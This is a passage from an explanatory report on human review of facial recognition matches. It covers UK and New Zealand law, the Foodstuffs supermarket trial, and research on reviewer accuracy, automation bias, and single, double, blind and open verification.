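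It is also uncertain which police actions count as significant decisions. An arrest plainly does, but a request to stop and talk is more doubtful because the person may legally refuse, although few people would feel free to walk away. If such a request doesn't count, the Act requires no human involvement at the stage where most false matches are discovered, and only the policing guidance provides for it.

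If a decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person, let them challenge it, and provide human intervention on request. The police can skip these safeguards for limited reasons, such as to protect national security or avoid obstructing an inquiry. According to the government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The review may therefore come after the harm, which is tolerable when an application has been frozen but much less so when someone is already in custody.

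### The planned British framework

The government accepts that the present rules are a patchwork. The Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) on 4 December 2025, and ministers published their response on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), they promise a statute giving the police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations, and a new independent oversight body to enforce standards.

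According to the accompanying announcement, the law will require independent tests of the software for bias by age, gender or race. The court in *Bridges* said the police should have looked into bias themselves. Officers will be able to use the technology only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. The new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The police and businesses, including shops, will have separate statutory codes of practice.

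The announcement makes no commitment on who must check a match, how many people must do it or what training they need. It mentions a human decision only when quoting Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who says he expects the technology to work well with "a real police officer making the final decision". The codes of practice would be a sensible place to require this.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would go into the statute and which into the code, and what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice. At recent deployments, he had seen forces work differently from one another despite four years of national guidance.

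The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new law, had not reached Parliament as of 17 November. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation of police technology eight days later, so members of Parliament may be able to ask about reviewers before they vote. Meanwhile, the government is paying to triple the number of vans with live cameras, which will give officers more alerts to adjudicate under the existing guidance.

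### New Zealand: review as one safeguard among several

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner can issue codes that adapt the Privacy Act 2020 to particular kinds of information. One of these, the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, came into force on 3 November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. It covers private companies, such as supermarkets, as well as public bodies.

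Under the code, an organisation must show that biometric processing is necessary for a lawful purpose, that it works, and that no reasonable alternative would pose less risk to privacy. The benefits must also be proportionate to that risk, taking into account the effects on Māori. The organisation must then adopt reasonable safeguards, which can include human oversight of the system's results. A separate rule requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that information is accurate before using it. A shop that acted on every alert without checking the faces would have trouble showing that it had complied with that rule.

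The code does not set a number of reviewers or an accuracy standard for them. How thorough a check must be depends on the risk, so a system that unlocks a staff door needs a less thorough check than one that leads guards to confront customers. Human review has a different legal role than in Britain because New Zealand's Privacy Act has no special restriction on solely automated decisions that an organisation could avoid by adding a reviewer. Instead, review helps show that the processing is proportionate, and a weak review makes this harder to show.

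### The Foodstuffs supermarket trial

The Commissioner had already applied this kind of reasoning to live facial recognition in shops. Foodstuffs North Island, a grocery co-operative, tested it in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024. Cameras compared every customer with the shop's own watchlist of people it had linked to seriously harmful behaviour, especially violence. When the system raised an alert, two trained staff had to verify the match before anyone acted on it.

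The cameras scanned faces nearly 226 million times, counting repeat scans of the same people, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these and left 534, or about 31%, unconfirmed. Staff therefore do not appear to have accepted alerts automatically, although some of the unconfirmed alerts may have concerned people who left before anyone could check.

These totals do not show how many customers staff misidentified. An alert that staff rejected was at most a software error. If two employees wrongly agreed that a customer was on the watchlist, the mistake would be among the 1,208 confirmed matches. At least one such case became public. In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua mistook a Māori woman for someone the shop had banned and told her to leave, although she offered to prove who she was. Foodstuffs blamed human error.

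Her offer to show identification was better evidence than either employee's view of the photographs. The two-person rule governed how staff confirmed a match, but after confirming it they seem to have stopped looking for reasons to doubt it.

The Commissioner, Michael Webster, published his inquiry in June 2025 and found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He considered scanning every customer highly intrusive, but found that the safeguards, including the two-person check, had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. The shops also deleted almost all images within a minute, kept children and vulnerable people off the watchlists, and limited access to trained staff. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold for an alert from 90% to 92.5%, which should have reduced the false matches that reached the reviewers. It also reviewed its procedures after misidentifications.

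The inquiry therefore gives little support to a retailer who wants to rely on human review alone. Webster approved a package of measures and said his finding was not a general approval of facial recognition. He remained concerned about bias, particularly against Māori and Pacific people, because the software came from overseas and nobody had properly tested it on New Zealand's population. He and the British judges in *Bridges* applied different laws but agreed that having people check the matches does not remove the need to find out whom the software misidentifies.

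## Choosing reviewers and setting up the comparison

None of the rules described so far sets a minimum accuracy for the person who checks a face match. They require someone "trained", "competent" or "authorised", but experiments suggest that meeting these requirements doesn't reliably predict who can match faces accurately. Passport officers with years of practice have done no better than students, and some people with no training have been as accurate as specialists. The reviewer's decision also depends on what the agency puts on the screen, because people who know the system's answer tend to move towards it.

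### How accurate reviewers are

The Australian Passport Office searches each applicant's photograph against its existing passport photographs, to catch people applying under a second name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this work in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants saw an application photograph and eight candidates that commercial software had picked from a database of more than a million. On half the lists, one of the eight was an earlier photograph of the applicant, typically taken six to ten years before. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant's face or answer that it wasn't there.

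The 24 passport officers, who check such lists in their daily work, got 48% right, the same as 48 untrained students and members of the public. Seven facial examiners, who specialise in detailed forensic comparison, got 69%. Choosing at random among the nine possible answers would give 11%, so the officers did better than chance, but rejecting every list without looking would have given 50%.

The examiners overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else. They did better because they picked the wrong face less often, the error that sends police after an innocent person. Seven examiners is a very small group, though, and real work may be harder than the test because people tend to get worse at spotting things that rarely occur. By one estimate, only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent.

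Reviewers still make mistakes when they can see the person face to face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared a photograph with someone standing in front of them, much as a police officer does after a live alert. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports the broadest comparison of specialists. Participants compared 20 pairs of photographs chosen to be very difficult. All except the students had three months and could use image software. They rated each pair from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people). The accuracy figure below is the chance that someone rates a random same-person pair higher than a random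 different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect performance 1.

| Group | Number tested | Median accuracy | Share who beat the level that 95% of students fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers, who do faster checks | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
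| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | About 5%, by definition |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 1 | 0.96 | Not applicable |

The three groups of face specialists did not differ reliably. Each included at least one person who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. Choosing reviewers by job title therefore improves the odds of getting a good one but doesn't guarantee it. The fingerprint examiners' result is also a reason for agencies to be cautious about giving face matches to their fingerprint bureaus.

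Examiners were seldom both confident and wrong. They gave the strongest "same person" rating to just 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people.

### Training, experience and selection

The Australian passport officers' individual scores on the candidate lists ranged from 20% to 85%. They had between two months and 26 years of service, and the longer-serving officers were no more accurate. One likely reason is that officers rarely find out whether they were right. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) points out that experience can improve accuracy only when people get feedback on their decisions.

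Training has a weak record too. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as "small and inconsistent", and in the 2014 passport study the officers' accuracy was unrelated to how much training they had received. White and colleagues reported in 2015 that nobody had tested whether the professional guidelines for training in face comparison worked, and that some of the recommended methods had failed in experiments. Results are more promising for teaching people to concentrate on the features that best distinguish faces, and for telling them after each decision whether they were right.

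Facial examiners get long training and work alongside other specialists, which may be why they are good at comparing faces. People who are already good at it may also be the ones who stay in the job. The Passport Office had no formal selection process when White and colleagues tested its staff, so the study's data can't separate the two explanations.

Requiring a day's course probably won't make officers much better at comparing faces, but a short course is still worth having. It can teach them that a similarity score isn't a probability, that a candidate list may contain nobody relevant, and when to refuse an image. Officers often lack even this training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government audit which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

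Testing people before giving them the job looks more promising. Differences in ability are large and fairly stable from one test to the next, so White and colleagues recommended selecting staff by their scores, at little cost. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the candidate-list test to seven super-recognisers, who got 76% right, against 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. On a separate test using pairs of images, the three groups scored 97%, 90% and 82% respectively. The groups are too small to show that super-recognisers are better than examiners, but the super-recognisers clearly beat the students. *Selecting police super-recognisers* used the candidate-list test on police officers and also confirmed that those it selected had superior ability.

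An agency should ask which test a candidate described as a "super-recogniser" passed, because Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) found in *When two fields collide* that researchers define the term and test for it inconsistently. Many super-recognisers may also be overconfident. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that super-recognisers' answers cluster at the confident ends of the scale, while examiners use the whole scale and agree with one another more. In Phillips and colleagues' test, super-recognisers were more likely than examiners to be certain that two photographs of the same person showed different people.

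"Competent" should mean that the reviewer has recently passed a test that resembles the actual task. For a police unit, the test would include probe images as poor as the ones it normally receives and many candidate lists that contain no correct match. The pass mark should at least be well above what untrained people score. A reviewer who will have to defend a conclusion in court also needs a method that other people can follow, which natural talent doesn't provide.

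### Comparing two faces feature by feature

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an American body that writes guidance for practitioners, recommends a method called morphological analysis. The examiner compares the faces one feature at a time instead of relying on an overall impression. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Analysis.** The examiner studies the probe image and notes the resolution, lighting, camera angle and anything that hides or distorts the face. This determines which features are usable, and if there are too few, the comparison stops.
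2. **Comparison.** The examiner works through a standard list that includes the outline of the face, hairline, forehead, eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth, chin, ears, lines, scars and marks. For each feature, the examiner compares shape, relative size and position, and records similarities and differences.
3. **Evaluation.** The examiner asks whether expression, ageing, weight, make-up or the camera could explain the differences, and how unusual the similarities are. The conclusion goes on a scale of support for one answer or the other.
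4. **Verification.** Another examiner reviews the work.

The guidance discourages examiners from identifying people by measuring distances on the photographs, because the lens and the angle of the head change those distances.

Evaluation is the hardest step after a database search. The software has already picked out faces with a similar general shape and proportions, so a reviewer will nearly always find several features that agree, as the analyst in Robert Williams's case did. A difference that nothing can explain, such as a permanent scar or a differently shaped ear, counts for more than a long list of ordinary similarities. A good form would therefore ask the reviewer for both the matching features and the best reason to think the two people are different.

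The method has some indirect support. White and colleagues note that examiners' advantage over other people is greatest when they have longer to look and the images are good, as one would expect if the advantage came from careful study of details. This is a problem for live use, where the reviewer lacks the time, and often the image quality, to work through the list.

### When the reviewer already knows the system's answer

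In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how much a stated answer influences people. They gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with 12 pairs of faces. For most volunteers, each pair was labeled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. The labels were uninformative because every pair had one label in half the surveys and the opposite label in the other half.

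Volunteers wrongly judged 25% of the different-person pairs to be the same person when the pairs were labelled "same", and 17% when they were labelled "different". A group that saw no labels made this mistake on 19%. Telling volunteers that the labels came from a computer rather than a human made no difference, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces.

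The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers needed before answering "same", but didn't make them worse at telling the pairs apart. Inattention doesn't seem to be the cause, so telling reviewers to pay more attention may not help much. The finding raises a concern about required review because a system sends reviewers only the pairs it has matched, so every pair effectively arrives labeled "same".

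A label that is usually right helps people compare faces, but less than it could. In Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022), online participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then, in most groups, another 84 with a simulated system's answers beside them. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83% with a system that was right 97.6% of the time, and from 77% to 84% with one that was right 92.9% of the time. In all five experiments, people with an accurate system did worse than the system alone because they overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones.

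In their fifth and most worrying experiment, Carragher and Hancock set one system to give wrong answers only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants should have caught these errors easily, but their accuracy on those pairs fell when the system was wrong. In the first experiment, people who were better at comparing faces didn't gain more from the system's help, so selecting reviewers by a face-comparison test may not be enough to ensure that they supervise software well.

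But participants didn't follow the system blindly. A system that was right only 55% of the time left their accuracy unchanged, even when nobody had told them how poor it was. They seem to have noticed that its answers were unreliable, which would be harder with a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

Nearly all these participants were members of the public. Stewart and Kukucka doubt that trained reviewers would resist the influence better. They cite the one study that directly compared forensic experts with novices, in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

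### Scores and candidate lists

An agency can hide the similarity score from the reviewer, show it from the start, or reveal it after the reviewer has answered. The experiments give little support to the argument that showing the score might help a reviewer judge when to trust the system. Carragher and Hancock's participants did about as well with a score as with a plain "same" or "different". In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found the same when only 10% of the pairs showed different people. They also found that participants' answers could shift towards "match".

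Scores can change how similar faces look to people. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 members of the public a still of a robber and photos of three candidates, with scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. Participants rated whichever face had the 98 as the most similar to the robber. But the scores did not affect whom they identified, since the face with the 98 got about a third of the identifications, as did each of the others. More alarmingly, 74% of participants identified one of the three, although all were presumably innocent.

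The order of candidates can have a similar effect on professionals. In a 2012 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues changed the position of the matching print in lists from a fingerprint search system, then slipped the lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. The experiment included 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. According to Stewart and Kukucka's account, examiners spent longer on the print at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one.

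Shuffling the list removes that cue and adds little work when there are eight candidates. It would add much more with 243, as in one of the searches in the Williams case. The right person, if listed at all, is usually near the top before shuffling, but afterwards the reviewer would have to study every face to find them. Shortening the list is probably better. Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that longer lists make people less accurate, and Carragher and Hancock report that this holds for professionals as well as novices. But a shorter list is more likely to leave out the person police are looking for. The software in the Australian study put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time in a test with 1.6 million mugshots, and would have done worse with surveillance stills.

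Research on eyewitness lineups suggests that showing the candidates one at a time should discourage reviewers from picking the closest match when none of them is a good one. But if four candidates look equally like the suspect, the resemblance is weak evidence against any one of them, and a reviewer who sees each face separately may not notice. The reviewer could judge every face alone first and then see the accepted ones side by side.

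Revealing the score after the reviewer has recorded an answer is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't remove the score's influence. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge pairs of faces alone, see the answer of a system that was right 92% of the time, and then answer again. When the system was wrong, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 33% of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, and in about 7% of the cases where they had been certain.

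The record should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer, with a reason for any change. An agency mainly concerned about false matches could go further and allow reviewers to change their answer after seeing the score only from "same" to "different". In live use, reviewers will know there has been an alert, but the screen can still leave out the score.

### Names, records and other background

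The case for withholding a candidate's criminal record is stronger than the case for hiding the score. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with random facts about the candidates. One was described as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 participants who identified somebody, 51% chose the man with similar crimes, 26% the prisoner and 23% the man from the Coast Guard.

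The experiment has weaknesses. Each participant saw only one such list, and most did badly on an attention check. Most participants were white, and the faces were all Black in this task but all white in the score task, so the two tasks don't show whether a criminal record influences people more than a score does. But work with professionals supports the same conclusion. Stewart and Kukucka describe an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

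A candidate's record of similar robberies may be relevant to the investigation, but it isn't evidence about whether two photographs show the same person. If the record influences the comparison and then appears in the warrant request as a separate reason for suspicion, the police have counted it twice. A prison record proving that a candidate was locked up at the time of the crime is also important, but a detective can check it after the comparison.

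The reviewer needs the dates of the photographs, which help to explain signs of ageing, and details of the camera, which may explain distortion. Stewart and Kukucka recommend linear sequential unmasking, in which decision-makers never see irrelevant information and see relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible, with a record of when they saw it. For a face match, the reviewer would first see the two images and their dates. The detective would keep the name, the criminal record and the description of the crime from the reviewer.

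### Poor images, doubtful answers and time limits

Someone should decide whether the probe image is good enough before seeing any candidates. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* that fingerprint examiners were more likely to call a crime-scene print suitable when another print was beside it, even one from a different person. The effect persisted for highly unsuitable prints. Detroit's vetting form follows the right order by requiring the examiner to assess the image before the search.

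A fixed minimum for image quality, such as a number of pixels between the eyes, is easy to check and hard for a detective pressing for a result to dispute. It will sometimes exclude the only image of a serious crime. It also misses other problems, like the hat in the Porcha Woodruff case, so the examiner still needs the power to refuse an image that passes. Covered faces are a particular risk. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people leaned more on the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked, even though masks also leave the algorithm less of the face to work with.

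Reviewers should also be able to answer "inconclusive". Without that option, an unsure reviewer has to guess, and the officer who receives an answer of "same" can't tell whether it was a guess or a confident identification. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants' unaided answers were right 57% of the time when they said they were guessing and 74% when they said they were sure. Phillips and colleagues' scale, modeled on forensic examiners' wording, has a midpoint for evidence that supports neither answer.

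If reviewers can answer "inconclusive", some will use it to avoid difficult decisions, and the agency will lose some genuine leads. A worse danger is that a detective reads "inconclusive" as "possibly him". The rule should give an inconclusive answer the same effect as a rejection, so nobody may act on the match, though the detective can look for a better image.

In the laboratory, shorter time limits only slightly reduced the accuracy of people who had a system's help. Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair for two, five or ten seconds. With the system's help, participants got 78%, 79% and 80% right, respectively. Its help improved their accuracy more at two seconds than at ten, and they changed their answers more often. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but the system made only two in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

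Ten seconds is still very short by professional standards, since a forensic comparison can take days or weeks. There is rarely a good reason to limit the time for reviewing a retrospective search. In live use, the reviewer has only until the person has walked past, and a match not confirmed by then should lapse by default. Long shifts matter too. In Carragher and Hancock's test, participants in every group, with or without the system's help, became more likely to answer "same" as the test went on. Regular breaks might not fully prevent this, but agencies could at least check whether operators confirm more matches late in a shift.

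### What a less accurate judge can add

These choices may seem irrelevant if the software is more accurate than the reviewer. The real algorithm behind Carragher and Hancock's simulation got every pair in their test right, while people working alone averaged about 75%. In repeated experiments, people aided by an accurate system did worse than the system alone. On good images, it is fair to ask why a less accurate reviewer should be able to overrule the software.

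Overall accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a false match and rejecting a true one, but a review requirement doesn't. Suppose a reviewer accepts a share *a* of the true matches and a share *b* of the false ones. The odds that a confirmed match is correct are then *a*/*b* times the odds before review. A reviewer who accepts true matches more often than false ones therefore improves those odds, even without being better than the software.

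Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted 72% of same-person pairs and 25% of different-person pairs when the label was "same", a ratio of about 2.9. If a third of a system's alerts were false, about 15% of the matches confirmed by reviewers like these would be false. Without labels, the ratio was about 3.7, which would lower that share to 12%, although some of the difference may be chance. Either way, the reviewers would reject more than a quarter of the true matches. Losing that many is reasonable when the next step is an arrest, but not when it is looking up a public record.

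The calculation works only if reviewers can spot the particular errors the software makes. Howard and colleagues warn that people and algorithms both tend to confuse faces of the same sex, age and race. Carragher and Hancock's data are a little more encouraging. For pairs that showed different people, the algorithm's similarity scores were only weakly related to how difficult people found the pair (a correlation of −0.27, compared with 0.56 for same-person pairs). Two people whose faces the software scores as similar therefore won't necessarily look alike to a reviewer. But the algorithm made no errors on these pairs, and the pairs an algorithm does get wrong may also be harder for people.

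A skilled reviewer can add much more. Phillips and colleagues averaged each examiner's ratings with an algorithm's scores. With the best algorithm, the median result was a perfect 1.0, better than either achieved alone. Examiners gained nothing from the weakest algorithm, which was about as good as a typical student. For averaging to help, the algorithm has to be reasonably accurate and the two judgements have to be made separately, which is another reason to record the reviewer's answer before revealing the score. Few review rules provide for averaging, but an agency could require a high combined score as well as the reviewer's confirmation.

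People can also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with comparing faces. The camera may have picked up a face on a poster, the watchlist may have the wrong name beside a photograph, or the suspect may have been in prison on the day of the crime. None of this can be detected from the two templates the software compares or from two cropped photographs, so the agency needs to give these checks to somebody who has the whole file.

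## Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only with false matches that the first one accepts. If the same faces fool both reviewers, the second check takes time and catches nothing, so the benefit depends on how often they make different mistakes. An agency can stop one reviewer from influencing the other, but both may still be fooled when two strangers look alike.

### What two confirmations are worth

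Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches they see. (All the rates in this example are illustrative.) If their mistakes are independent, both confirm 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the false matches. If they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, the figure is higher. For two reviewers with the same error rate *p*, whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both confirm a false match is:

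*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and the correlation is 0.5, both reviewers confirm 12% of false matches (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8).

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose a third of false matches involve close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 60% of those and none of the others. Each reviewer then accepts 20% of all false matches, and two reviewers both accept 12%. With a third reviewer of the same kind, all three would accept about 7%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept less than 1%, so Detroit's three signatures could provide much less protection against false matches than they appear to.

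Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each reviewer accepts 90% of them, both accept 81% when their errors are independent and 85.5% when the correlation is 0.5. The table applies these rates to 300 matches, of which 100 are false.

| Illustrative example | True matches confirmed, out of 200 | False matches confirmed, out of 100 | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
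|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 162 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Two reviewers, correlation of 0.5 | 171 | 12 | 6.6% |
| Two reviewers, correlation of 1 | 180 | 20 | 10% |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer removes 16 false matches and 18 true ones. That trade-off is worthwhile before an arrest, but perhaps not when police are looking for a missing child.

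The table assumes that the first reviewer stays as careful as before. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check may let more doubtful matches through. If the first reviewer's error rate doubled to 40% while the second's stayed at 20%, and their errors were independent, both would confirm 8% of false matches instead of 4%.

### Experiments on pairs and groups

Many experiments on groups combine judgments that people made alone. In *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching* (White, Burton and colleagues, 2013), 30 students rated how similar the two faces were in each of 168 pairs, from 1 to 7. On the accuracy scale used earlier for facial examiners, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1, individuals averaged 0.91. Averaging two people's ratings raised this to 0.95. On a harder test with 62 online participants, the same averaging raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77.

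Combining yes-or-no answers worked less well. When White and colleagues paired the answers of 300 people and counted every split as "same person", the pairs were less accurate than individuals. Groups of four did better than individuals, but among the 47 weakest participants, groups needed eight members to do so. Legal rules usually require a yes or a no, which discards information about how confident each reviewer is. If one reviewer thinks a match is slightly likely and the other is sure it's wrong, averaging their ratings would reflect that difference.

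The wording of the question also matters. In another of their experiments, some participants rated how similar two images were, while others rated how likely they were to show the same person. Individuals scored 0.72 with the similarity question and 0.81 with the identity question. Pairs scored 0.78 and 0.88. On average, one person answering the identity question did slightly better than two people answering the similarity question. Review forms should ask about identity, and changing the wording costs nothing.

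Groups also help with candidate lists. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) describes a task modelled on passport checks, in which students compared an applicant with four faces picked by software. Averaging three people's separate ratings raised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.94. Groups of three chosen from people who had scored well on earlier tests reached 0.96, so it's worth selecting good reviewers as well as combining their ratings. Increasing group size beyond eight added little accuracy.

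Averaging two reviewers' judgments may help partly because it balances someone who says "match" too readily against someone who says it too seldom. Requiring both to confirm a match doesn't have this effect, because the more reluctant reviewer then decides most cases. That rule protects innocent people but may reject many true matches.

In *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) instead asked pairs of students to discuss the images and agree on an answer. Pairs were more accurate than people working alone. Having an experimenter in the room didn't help individuals, so the benefit probably didn't come from being watched. In a later experiment, 36 students judged difficult faces alone, then with a partner, then alone again. The better member of each pair averaged 81% alone at the start, and the pairs averaged 87%. The weaker members also improved when they worked alone again,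 while a separate group that never worked in pairs did not improve. Joint review might therefore be good training even for an agency that doesn't want to use it in real cases.

It is less clear that the discussion itself makes pairs accurate. In one experiment, 96 students judged half of a set of 84 difficult pairs of faces alone and half with a partner. Individuals scored 0.86 and pairs who conferred scored 0.91, but averaging the answers that partners had given alone worked about as well. The more accurate partner's decision largely predicted the pair's answer after discussion, so discussion seems to help mainly when the better reviewer persuades the other.

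These studies support using more than one person, but none tested the usual legal rule, in which two people must each confirm a match. The volunteers were mostly students with no rank over one another, and no suspect was waiting on their decision, so police reviewers may find it harder to disagree with each other than the volunteers did.

### Blind and open verification

In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know the first examiner's conclusion, while in open verification they do. Studies that directly compare the two methods with fingerprints are hard to find, but there is good evidence on how often fingerprint examiners make the same mistakes when they work independently.

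Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, studied 72 examiners who compared crime-scene-style prints with prints from known people. Pairs of prints from different people were difficult lookalikes found by searching an FBI database of 58 million people. When two prints came from the same finger, examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 8.8% of comparisons. A second examiner would have caught an estimated 81% of those errors and repeated 19%. If errors were independent, the second examiner would have repeated only about 9%. Under the formula above, these figures imply a weak correlation between examiners' errors, roughly 0.11.

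Wrongly declaring a match was much rarer. In the initial test, five of the 169 examiners made six such errors in total. More than 20 other examiners compared each of those six pairs of prints, and none made the same error. This is encouraging, but six errors are too few to estimate how often a second examiner would repeat a false identification. It would also be a mistake to assume the same low correlation for faces. White and colleagues found that some photographs of different people consistently looked more alike than some photographs of the same person, which can lead separate reviewers to make the same error.

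A second review can help even when the same person does it. Fingerprint examiners who saw the same prints again about seven months later, without being told they were repeats, corrected about 70% of their wrong exclusions. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026) reports that combining several decisions by one observer also improves face matching. Repeat review could be useful in a small police unit with time to spare, though one person looking twice would not satisfy the EU's two-person rule.

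The evidence on open verification comes from firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, a field study of real casework found that examiners disagreed on 42.3% of proposed conclusions when the second examiner was blind, and on only 12.5% when the second examiner knew the first conclusion. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that knowing the first conclusion had more effect when the first examiner had the higher professional status.

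Scurich and Albright also describe an examiner who wrongly matched bullets in a 2023 proficiency test. A colleague who knew the examiner's conclusion verified it, agreeing "without any further discussion". Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon this practice, known as open verification, because it can reinforce an error while making it look as if two people reached the same conclusion independently.

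Non-blind verification probably does give a false appearance of independence, but the field study doesn't prove that blind verification is more accurate. Nobody knew the correct answers in those cases, and a blind examiner may disagree because of a new mistake. The disagreements were about the strength of the evidence, so some may have been small. Still, if examiners disagree about 42% of conclusions when they work separately, an agency that sees disagreement about only 12% is missing much of the uncertainty in its conclusions.

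Blind verification is feasible in casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that a laboratory completed 40 blind verifications in firearms work between 2015 and 2018. The examiners knew they were doing a blind verification. In face matching, a second reviewer with that knowledge could infer the first reviewer's answer if the agency sends only confirmed matches for a second review.

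### Three ways to arrange the second review

An agency can hide the first reviewer's answer, show it, or have the two reviewers work together.

| | Independence | Speed | Disagreement | Effect of a senior second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second review | Highest, but the same images can still mislead both | Both can work at the same time | Shows up clearly and needs a rule | None on the first answer, if the system records it beforehand |
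| First answer visible | Low, especially if the first reviewer is respected | The second must wait for the first, but may then be quick | Less common, and the second reviewer may not voice doubts | Can overrule the first, who may also guess what the senior wants |
| Joint discussion | Lost once the discussion starts | Depends on the discussion | Often disappears into a single answer | May decide the outcome by speaking first |

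Even in a blind review, an agency can reveal the first reviewer's decision indirectly. If both reviewers must confirm a match, the agency can save work by sending the second reviewer only the matches that the first accepted, but the second reviewer then knows what the first decided. The first review has also removed most of the false matches. In the example of 300 matches, a third were false to begin with, but only 10% of those reaching the second reviewer would be, and people tend to get worse at spotting errors when they are rare.

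Mixing in some rejected matches helps with both problems. If the agency added 50 of the 100 matches that the first reviewer had rejected, the second reviewer would see 250 cases instead of 200, and 24% of them would be false. The extra work is modest, and the rejected matches would remain rejected whatever the second reviewer decided.

Even if the second reviewer can't see the first reviewer's answer, both know that the software matched the pair, which may bias them toward the same answer. A properly blind procedure would therefore also include some pairs that the software had not matched.

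Open review is easier to run, and it lets a second person check the reasoning in the first one's notes, for instance whether a scar listed as a matching feature is visible in both images. The agency shouldn't count that check as a separate identification. It could get both a separate identification and a check on the reasoning by asking the second reviewer to compare the faces before reading the notes.

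Discussion may bring out missed details, but it can also give too much weight to rank. In the firearms study, the odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher for higher-status examiners. Some of them may have been more skilled and so deserved more influence. In face matching, however, years of experience are a poor guide to accuracy, so the senior reviewer's view may prevail even when the junior reviewer is right.

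One of the two can be a senior reviewer, but each should record an answer before learning the other's. The senior reviewer should preferably not be in charge of the investigation, since a supervisor who wants an arrest has a reason to confirm the match, and the junior reviewer has a reason to agree with the supervisor.

When there is time, the best arrangement is probably for the two reviewers to record their answers separately and then discuss only their disagreements. This keeps the benefit of independent judgments and lets the reviewers learn from each other, as the weaker partners seem to have done in Dowsett and Burton's experiments.

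### What to do when reviewers disagree

Reviewers who work separately will sometimes disagree, and an agency's rule for handling disagreements can matter as much as its reviewers' skill. The table uses the same illustrative error rates as before and assumes that all errors are independent.

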